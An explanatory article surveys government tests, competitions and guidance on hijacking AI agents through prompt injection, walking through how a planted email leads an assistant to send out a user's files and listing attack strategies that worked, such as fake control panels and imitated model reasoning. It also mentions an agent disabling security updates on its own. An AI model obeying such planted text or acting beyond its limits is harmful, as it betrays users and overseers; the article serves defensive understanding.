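# Government guidance and consultations on security threats to AI agents

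## AI agents, the ways they are attacked, and the agencies involved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, connected to tools, chooses and carries out actions with limited human supervision. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to the text it receives. On its own, it can draft an email. If a developer connects it to a mailbox, it can also send the email, and anyone who can influence what the model writes may then be able to send email from that mailbox.

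Since January 2025, government bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore have worked on security threats to AI agents. They have tested how easily an outsider can take over an agent, asked companies and researchers for evidence, and advised organisations that build or buy agents. Most of their documents call these systems "agentic AI", but American documents since autumn 2026 call them "super intelligence agents". Very little of this work is legally binding.

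### What an agent consists of

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they wrote together. It describes an agent as a model with external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. The designer also sets goals, permissions and "triggers", the conditions that make the agent start to act.

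These parts work in a loop. The developer writes standing instructions that describe the agent's job, and the user adds a task. The model reads both and writes out a next step, which may be a request to use a tool, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a command. Since a model only produces text, ordinary software around it has to carry out the request and then add the result to the text the model reads on the next round. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, calls this software "scaffolding". Memory is a store of notes from earlier rounds or sessions, which the scaffolding later adds to the text the model reads. Some agents also start sub-agents, give each a piece of the task, and take in their reports much as they take in a tool's output.

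A plain chatbot stops after the first piece of text. The six agencies make a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes text, images, audio or video for people to use, and agentic AI, which operates other software without waiting for a person. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have acted on its own bad answer by making a payment or deleting a file. Agents also get looser tasks, such as the agencies' example "minimise downtime for this server", so the model has to fill in the steps. Many products that companies sell as chatbots can now browse the web or read a user's email, and for security purposes those are agents.

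### How one email can redirect an assistant

Take an assistant that can read its user's inbox, open the user's cloud files and send email. An attacker who knows only the user's email address could proceed like this:

1. The attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking message, perhaps about an invoice. Further down it contains a few sentences addressed to the assistant, with the instruction to email the five largest files in the cloud drive to an outside address.
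2. The user, who may never open the message, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The scaffolding fetches the new messages and places their full text in the model's input, after the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model produces its next step from all of that text. If the attacker's sentences carry enough weight, the next step is a request to list the files in the drive by size, and the one after that is a request to send them.
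5. The scaffolding checks whether the assistant has permission to open the drive and send email. It does, so both requests go through.
6. The model then writes the summary, and the user sees exactly what they asked for.

This is a type of prompt injection, an attack that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The attack is indirect when the instructions are in data the model reads, as here, and direct when the attacker types them in. The US standards body calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

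The file theft in the example comes from a real test. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published on 17 January 2025, describes how staff at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, planted a similar instruction in the data of simulated agents. Their instruction also told the agent to delete the original files and the sent email, then email the user a ransom demand. The six agencies describe a simpler variant, in which a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

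CAISI traces this kind of attack to an old weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data. Current agents generally combine the two into one input. Developers can label an email as data, but the labels are just more text for the model to process, so they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in an email, because agents are often meant to act on emails. A request for the March report may be worded identically whether it comes from a colleague or an attacker.

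Training helps against known attacks but has been a poor guarantee against new ones. In the January 2025 tests, attacks that the testers wrote for one particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so an attacker who can easily send the same email twenty times may succeed even if the first one fails.

Besides email, hostile text can enter a model's input through web searches and tools, since a tool may return any text, including instructions. In multi-agent systems, one agent's output is the next one's input, so an agent that fully trusts a compromised one spreads the attack.

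### Some terms from computer security

Official guidance uses security terms that are decades older than language models. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody changes data or systems without permission, and availability means that both are there when legitimate users need them. A single run of CAISI's ransom scenario damages all three. Emailing the files breaches confidentiality, deleting the originals harms availability, and the missing sent email harms integrity because the mailbox no longer shows what happened.

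Least privilege is the practice of giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The six agencies give two small examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from a prompt injection but does not stop the injection from arriving. An assistant that can read mail but cannot open the cloud drive will not leak the drive's files, whatever instructions a malicious email contains. Restricting access also makes an agent less useful, and in one of the agencies' scenarios an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to reduce friction.

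A confused deputy is a trusted program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. The email assistant is an example. The assistant has rights over the user's files and the attacker doesn't, so every permission check in step 5 correctly passes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the logs also look legitimate, which delays detection.

Other attacks begin before the agent starts work. An agent's supply chain is everything its builder takes from outside, such as the model, software libraries, tool connectors and datasets. An attacker who compromises one of these components gains whatever access the agent has given it. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to degrade or bias its decisions. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system or, in a model, hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Attackers can plant a backdoor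 in a model by poisoning its training data. A poisoned model carries its flaw to everyone who uses it, unlike a prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged and has to reach the agent while it runs.

An agent can cause harm without being attacked. The six agencies suggest that an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid reboots. In their October 2026 document, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call serious cases "SI control incidents" and define the term narrowly. The agent must take significant actions that break the operator's limits, and neither the operator nor any adversary may have directed it to. The hijacked email assistant does not count, because an adversary directed it.

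### The agencies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a US Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce them. It has set US standards for data encryption and the internet, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026).

NIST's AI centre has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In mid-2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as a turn away from "safety". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The hijacking tests of January 2025 were therefore the US AI Safety Institute's work, although the online write-up, which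 NIST updated that December, credits CAISI throughout.

The centre's latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST gives no date for the centre's renaming, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, used the new name on 12 October, so the change most likely happened between those dates. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term does not imply a more powerful kind of system, and that agencies need not rewrite older documents.

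NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's own page, lists tasks including voluntary standards, voluntary testing agreements with developers, and the search for backdoors in the AI systems of US adversaries. The centre is small for these tasks. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It also cites two anonymous former officials who described a request that staff report informally to a White House office.

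NIST's AI consortium, a separate body, brings together companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measurement. It also dropped "safety" from its name, in May 2026, and press reports sometimes confuse the two bodies. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of one of the consortium's task groups commented on the October 2026 guidance before publication.

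The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects federal civilian networks and coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

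Most of their partners abroad are part of signals intelligence agencies, which makes them more like the NSA than CISA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre belong to their countries' equivalents. These agencies see a good deal of hostile activity that they cannot publish, so they may have evidence for a threat even when their public advice cites no documented case.

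The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government research body that tests advanced AI models. It is separate from Britain's cyber security centre. Its red teamers (testers who attack a system with its owner's or organiser's consent) helped the Americans develop the January 2025 attacks. Singapore's national cyber security authority, the Cyber Security Agency, has written its own guidance on agents and was not among the six agencies that wrote the May 2026 document.

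### What the documents can and cannot require

Official publications on agents differ a great deal in force. A test report, such as the one on hijacking, records what testers did and found, and imposes no requirements. A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which a US agency asks for evidence and views. It creates no obligations, including any obligation to reply. A draft for consultation is the proposed text of a guide or standard, open to comment and liable to change. In August 2026, for instance, NIST sought comments on a draft about using AI for cyber security reporting.

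Finished guidance is usually voluntary too, even when firmly worded. The six agencies write that organisations should use agentic AI only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but a company that ignores them breaks no law. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the October document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models, and notes that it is also voluntary. Such guidance can still gain some force indirectly if a customer writes it into a contract or an auditor uses it as the standard for reasonable care.

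Binding law comes from legislatures and from regulators with enforcement powers, and it applies to agents mostly through general duties that predate them. The October document sets out voluntary reporting alongside legal duties. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, at the reporting stage developers should meet their legal duties, including any duty to report cyber security incidents to CISA, and should voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. Under that arrangement, a developer whose agent breaks out of its limits without causing a legally reportable incident may keep the breakout to itself.

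## January 2025 to 2026: US and British tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, published the results of its attempts to hijack agents running on one commercial model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024, and earlier tests had placed it among the best at resisting hijacking. The institute and its British counterpart have since taken part in comparisons between models and in public competitions with hundreds of attackers.

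### The January 2025 experiment

The testers used AgentDojo, free software that researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, wrote for testing agents. It gives the agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, travel, the workplace chat service Slack, and banking. In each test scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary job, and the data it reads along the way contains a planted instruction to do something else. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the planted task.

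The institute's staff first spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. They fixed bugs in its scenarios and connected it to Inspect, a testing framework from the British institute. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the record of their released code, they also dropped some low-quality tasks, and most of their fixes were added to the original Zurich version. Such repairs affect the results because a broken scenario can record an attack as failed even when the model obeyed the attacker.

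They also added planted tasks for three risks that AgentDojo had not covered:

- Remote code execution. The agent gets a command line on a simulated user's computer, and the planted text tells it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who achieves this can run any code on the machine and start a conventional cyberattack from there.
- Mass data theft. The planted text tells the agent to send out user data in bulk, for example every file in the user's cloud storage to an unknown recipient.
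- Automated phishing. The agent has to write a personalised email to everyone the user has a meeting with, including a link that supposedly leads to meeting notes but that the attacker could control.

CAISI reports that the agent frequently followed the planted instructions in all three areas.

The experiment's best-known result is that attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than standard ones. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. The American staff and red teamers from the British institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured them on other user tasks that they had held back, to guard against attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop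 them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, so they did not depend on detailed knowledge of the setting.

Anthropic's improvement was therefore real but narrow. The 11% figure applies to an attacker who copies published attacks, and the 81% figure to a skilled team that can test attacks on the model beforehand. Anyone who can buy access to a model can run such tests, so the higher figure is the better guide to a determined attacker. However, it comes from a simulation with one model, the only one the attackers chose to target.

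### Averages, single tasks and repeated attempts

CAISI also looked at five planted tasks separately: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code, phishing everyone the user was due to meet that day, and stealing and deleting the user's files for ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but that figure gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom scenario. The malicious script is the most worrying of the five because it succeeded often and would do serious damage. The ransom scenario rarely succeeded, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because a single success would do the user so much harm.

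Most test frameworks at the time, including AgentDojo, tried each attack once. Since a model can respond differently to identical input, CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The increase is smaller than one might expect, and the reason is instructive. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no influence on the next. All 25 attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^25, so the chance of at least one success is

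1 − (1 − *p*)^25.

The chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is about 0.72 at *p* = 0.05 and almost exactly 1 at *p* = 0.57, where the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion. CAISI measured an average of 80% after 25 attempts, so the five tasks must have had very different success rates. If all five had succeeded 57% of the time, the average would have been practically 100%.

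The two averages also limit how similar the five tasks can have been. An average of 80% after 25 attempts means that, across the tasks, all 25 attempts failed 20% of the time. At least one task must have failed at least that often, which requires a single-attempt success rate *p* of about 6% or lower, because (1 − *p*)^25 must be at least 0.2. The other four tasks must then have averaged about 70% to bring the single-attempt average up to 57%. For instance, hypothetical single-attempt rates of 99%, 95%, 85%, 5% and 1% average 57%. After 25 attempts they become roughly 100%, 100%, 100%, 72% and 22%, an average of 79%.

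This derivation assumes independent attempts and one fixed success rate per task. The first assumption is reasonable when testers send identical text to the same model in separate runs, since the model retains nothing between them. The second is less secure, because if an attack works alongside some user jobs and almost never alongside others, part of the variation in success rates lies within a task. CAISI's breakdown does show large differences between tasks, with some well above 57% and others well below.

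A 5% chance of success is good for an attacker who can easily repeat the attack. CAISI limits its conclusion to applications where repeated attacks are possible, and some defences work by preventing them. For example, a mail filter that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages cuts the 72% chance of success to about 14%. CAISI's January 2026 request for information cites this work.

### Where agents sit in NIST's taxonomy of attacks

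Two months after the experiment, NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an updated reference work on attacks against machine learning, numbered NIST AI 100-2e2025. It names the attacks and their countermeasures so that developers, testers and standards writers can use the same vocabulary. Its authors include staff of the US and British AI institutes and of Cisco, a maker of network equipment and security products.

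The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to break (availability, integrity or privacy), by the attacker's access and abilities, and by how much the attacker knows about the system's training. It also separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts as a spam filter does, from generative AI. The attacks on predictive AI are evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. The attacks on generative AI are supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, and misuse, in which the user tries to get harmful output.

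Agents are a separate topic in the part on generative AI. Vassilev lists them in slides on the new edition as an addition to that part, along with supply chain attacks. An agent is a kind of system rather than a kind of attack, so the hijacking of the email assistant, for example, is a case of indirect prompt injection. The attacker wants to breach privacy and needs only the ability to put text where the agent will read it, with no knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

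The taxonomy spreads the threats to one agent across several headings, which matters to anyone using it as a checklist. Cisco explains that the diagram of generative AI attacks leaves out supply chain attacks because they do not violate any specific model. A reader who worked only from that diagram would miss a malicious tool connector. The taxonomy lists countermeasures and their known limits for each class of attack, but it does not measure how well any particular model resists an attack.

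### The DeepSeek comparison

In September 2025 CAISI also used hijacking tests to compare Chinese and American models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, dated 30 September, summarises the results for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability rather than security.

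In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on the user's login details. CAISI separately tested jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its restrictions. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

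"Twelve times more likely" doesn't show the actual risk. It could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and an organisation choosing a model would react very differently to the two. The ratio also depends heavily on which models form the baseline, and most objections to the evaluation concern the choice of models. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2, that same week. Hansen (2025), a reporter at MeriTalk, noted that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was missing from the American side. Google's Gemini was also missing.

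Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which CAISI left out of its comparison, was the easiest of 13 models to hijack in a public competition that Gray Swan, a security testing company, held in late 2025. It was easier to hijack than DeepSeek V3.1. The competition worked differently from CAISI's tests, so it does not refute them, but the gap between the American and DeepSeek models would probably have looked smaller if CAISI had included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", but the hijacking tests support only the narrower claim that three particular DeepSeek models were easier to hijack than the American models CAISI chose.

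It is also unclear exactly what CAISI compared. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models locally from their weights, the files that contain a trained model. That can be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. Testers have to reach those two through a company's service, which may add its own filters. An organisation that hosts a downloaded model has to supply filters itself, so a difference in results caused by filters would matter to buyers but would not be a property of the model.

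CAISI described its method for a later hijacking comparison more precisely, in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran 31 publicly known attacks on four attacker tasks, delivering them through an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, task and delivery route, CAISI picked the most successful attack on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on a separate set. This tests each model against the published attacks that work best on it, which is fairer than using the same attack on every model. But the 2025 experiment found a gap of 70 percentage points between the best public attack and the best new one, so these scores are better for ranking models than for estimating what a skilled attacker could do.

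### The public competitions

A government team can write only so many new attacks, and competitions bring in far more attackers. Gray Swan, founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs these competitions on an online platform where anyone may try to break AI models for prize money.

The British institute and several AI companies sponsored an early competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and the US and British institutes coordinated the judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules. Attacks planted in data had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The organisers then ran the best attacks on 19 models. A single attack produced a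 violation in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and after ten attacks most models were close to 100%.

The second competition dealt only with planted attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the results, and its co-authors included staff from CAISI, the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

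#### What counted as a success

Each scenario gave the participant a conversation between a user and an agent with one gap to fill, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. To win, the participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without the user noticing. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the participant tried to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In others, the participant tried to make an agent insert a backdoor when it was supposed to fix a bug.

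In most scenarios, two automatic judges decided whether an attack succeeded. One checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and the other, a language model, scored the agent's final answer for signs of the attack. The concealment rule makes the competition harder for attackers than AgentDojo and closer to ordinary use, where people read the final answer but seldom the log of every tool call. Attacks that worked but left an obvious trace did not count, so the success rates understate how often models carried out the harmful action. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of judged cases, and only a quarter to a half of those also passed the concealment check.

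#### Differences between models

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that use tools such as email or shopping services (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

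These are rates per try. Participants could experiment as much as they liked before submitting an attack, and every experiment counted as a try, including those by beginners. A rate of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a finished attack works once in 200 times. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally worked against, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of tries. It would probably have levelled off if the models had only had a few weak spots.

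Capability explains little of this variation between models. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were also harder to hijack. The spring competition had found a similarly loose link. Both results suggest that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability, and that buyers can't infer security from capability rankings.

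#### How attacks transfer

The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model in the competition and on two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually beat weaker ones. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on robust ones. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models.

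Dziemian and colleagues think that the attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks that better training removes. A simpler explanation also fits, that an attack has to be strong to beat a strong model. The two explanations are hard to separate with this data, especially since participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next. Under either explanation, an attacker does not need access to a company's particular model, because an attack developed on a tougher one has a good chance of working.

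Some attacks also carried over between tasks. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts that present the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the planted commands look like legitimate system controls. With small changes, this approach worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Texts that imitate the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of any strategy, 4.3%. Other successful attacks told the agent to stop its safety checks, or promised rewards and threatened punishment.

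#### How far to trust the ranking

The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different order, so the attackers can't have chosen models by reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. But a few very skilled people produced a large share of the successes, which may make the models they happened to spend time on look more vulnerable.

Companies with an interest in the outcome were closely involved. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models finished at the top. Gray Swan hosted the competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper, while the two government institutes gave feedback on the scoring and the text. The paper therefore shows less official independence than the AgentDojo experiment, which the institutes ran themselves. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI endorses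 the main findings and says it will use the competition data, including the participants' strategies, to improve its own measurements. The companies received only the attacks on their own models and on open models.

### Later rounds and newer models

The scores above are for models from 2024 and 2025 and are now out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with the British institute and the American centre still as partners. Another contest, a three-week bug bounty, targets agents inside software that companies ship.

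Scores for newer models come mostly from benchmarks, which rerun a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic published such a comparison when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, using Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Its figures come from that source and from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) on Schneier on Security, the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier.

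| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If the attempts were independent and the success rate were the same in every scenario, the figure for 15 attempts would have been about 38%. As in CAISI's five tasks, the successes must be concentrated in the scenarios where the model is weakest. Reporting a single attempt makes Sol look safer than it is, and extrapolating from the average rate makes it look less safe, so testers have to run repeated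 attempts. Few companies publish the results of such tests. In a 2026 comparison of four developers by the technology site VentureBeat, only Anthropic showed how success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, Google gave none for prompt injection, and Meta used a single AgentDojo score.

By December the ranking had changed again. Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public site with results from 17 benchmarks, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the hijacking scores, again within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) did best, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. Nvidia had worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the benchmarks, but the partnership evidently did not lead to a good score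 on this one. Google had gone from last place in the 2025 competition to first in about a year. This fits the view that developers can improve robustness by working on it, though the benchmark's attacks may also have changed.

Open models remain weaker on the whole, but resistance to hijacking no longer divides by country. Reflection AI tested 11 open models in late 2026 on its own version of AgentDojo. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were never hijacked in 949 attempts each, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was hijacked in 32.5% of attempts. Reflection AI used the same planted message, written to look as if it came from the user, against every model, and warns that the results do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The message hijacked the company's own model, Beam, in 3.1% of attempts, and in 0.3% after the company added a short instruction to ignore commands in tool output.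 Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most areas, including prompt injection, the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

Automated attackers may be the most important change since 2025, because they make attacks easy to repeat. OpenAI trains one, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that learn to defend themselves. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the 2025 competition and set GPT-Red on GPT-5.1. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers had succeeded in only a small share. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same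 price and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its products and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In Anthropic's table, attackers hijacked the same model within 15 attempts 20% of the time. The two figures measure different things, since Anthropic's table covers indirect injections, and each company published the figure that makes its own model look better.

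### From test scores to risk in use

A successful attack in any of these tests proves that somebody can hijack the model under the test's conditions. When all models face the same attacks, their scores also give a fair idea of which are more robust. The tests were not meant to measure how often anyone attacks the agents that companies and consumers use.

The tests were easier for attackers than real conditions in some ways and harder in others. Participants in the 2025 competition could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess what the agent is doing and which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that many put around their models. But real attackers may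 take several steps, plant texts in more than one place, or keep going for months.

Filters can greatly reduce the success of attacks. In an Anthropic test of agents that browse the web, 3.7% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded without the company's safeguards, according to The Space Lab. When Anthropic turned on safeguards that scan what the model reads and check risky actions before they happen, no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. However, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass all 129 scenarios about 7% of the time, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

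An agent's risk of being hijacked depends on how many attacks it receives as well as on how often they succeed. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 outside messages a day and is hijacked by 0.5% of attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack, it will be hijacked about once every 40 days. If one in 100,000 is, it will be hijacked about once every 11 years. Competitions and benchmarks can provide the success rate, but the number of attacks has to come from incident reports and the organisations that run agents.

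## 2025 and 2026: advice and warnings from individual national agencies

Participants in the 2025 hijacking competition found at least one working attack against every model, so an organisation that uses agents has to assume that some attacks will succeed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained why in December 2025 and advised developers to limit the damage. Agencies in Germany and France had published similar design principles that August. In early 2026, agencies in China, the Netherlands, Belgium and elsewhere had to deal with OpenClaw, a popular agent that many people had installed with unsafe settings.

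### Why SQL injection has a fix

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it because many security professionals assume that prompt injection is a new version of a problem they already know how to fix.

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by inserting whatever the visitor types into a ready-made command:

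`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Anna'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the command to

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer. In bad cases an attacker can also change the data or run code on the database server.

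Parameterised queries fix this. The developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it processes the text, so the text can't alter that structure. If the visitor enters an attack, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. Because the database doesn't have to recognise an attack, the fix also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

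A language model has no such gap, because it receives instructions and outside text as one input and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's sentence affect the prediction. David C sees training, data labels and detectors as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed in the way SQL injection was.

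He argues from how models work and gives no test results of his own, but the January 2025 experiment fits his argument because the model resisted published attacks much better than new ones. His certainty varies: he sometimes calls a permanent flaw very possible, but elsewhere tells security teams that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated" by any product. The first claim is easier to defend, since an argument about current models can't rule out a future design that handles instructions and data separately.

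### The British advice

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the trusted program check on whose behalf it is acting, but a language model can't make that check reliably. The designer should therefore assume that anyone who writes text the agent reads may gain control of the agent's tools. A company that wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system shouldn't connect that system to an agent that reads strangers' emails. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, David C writes, the task may not suit a language model.

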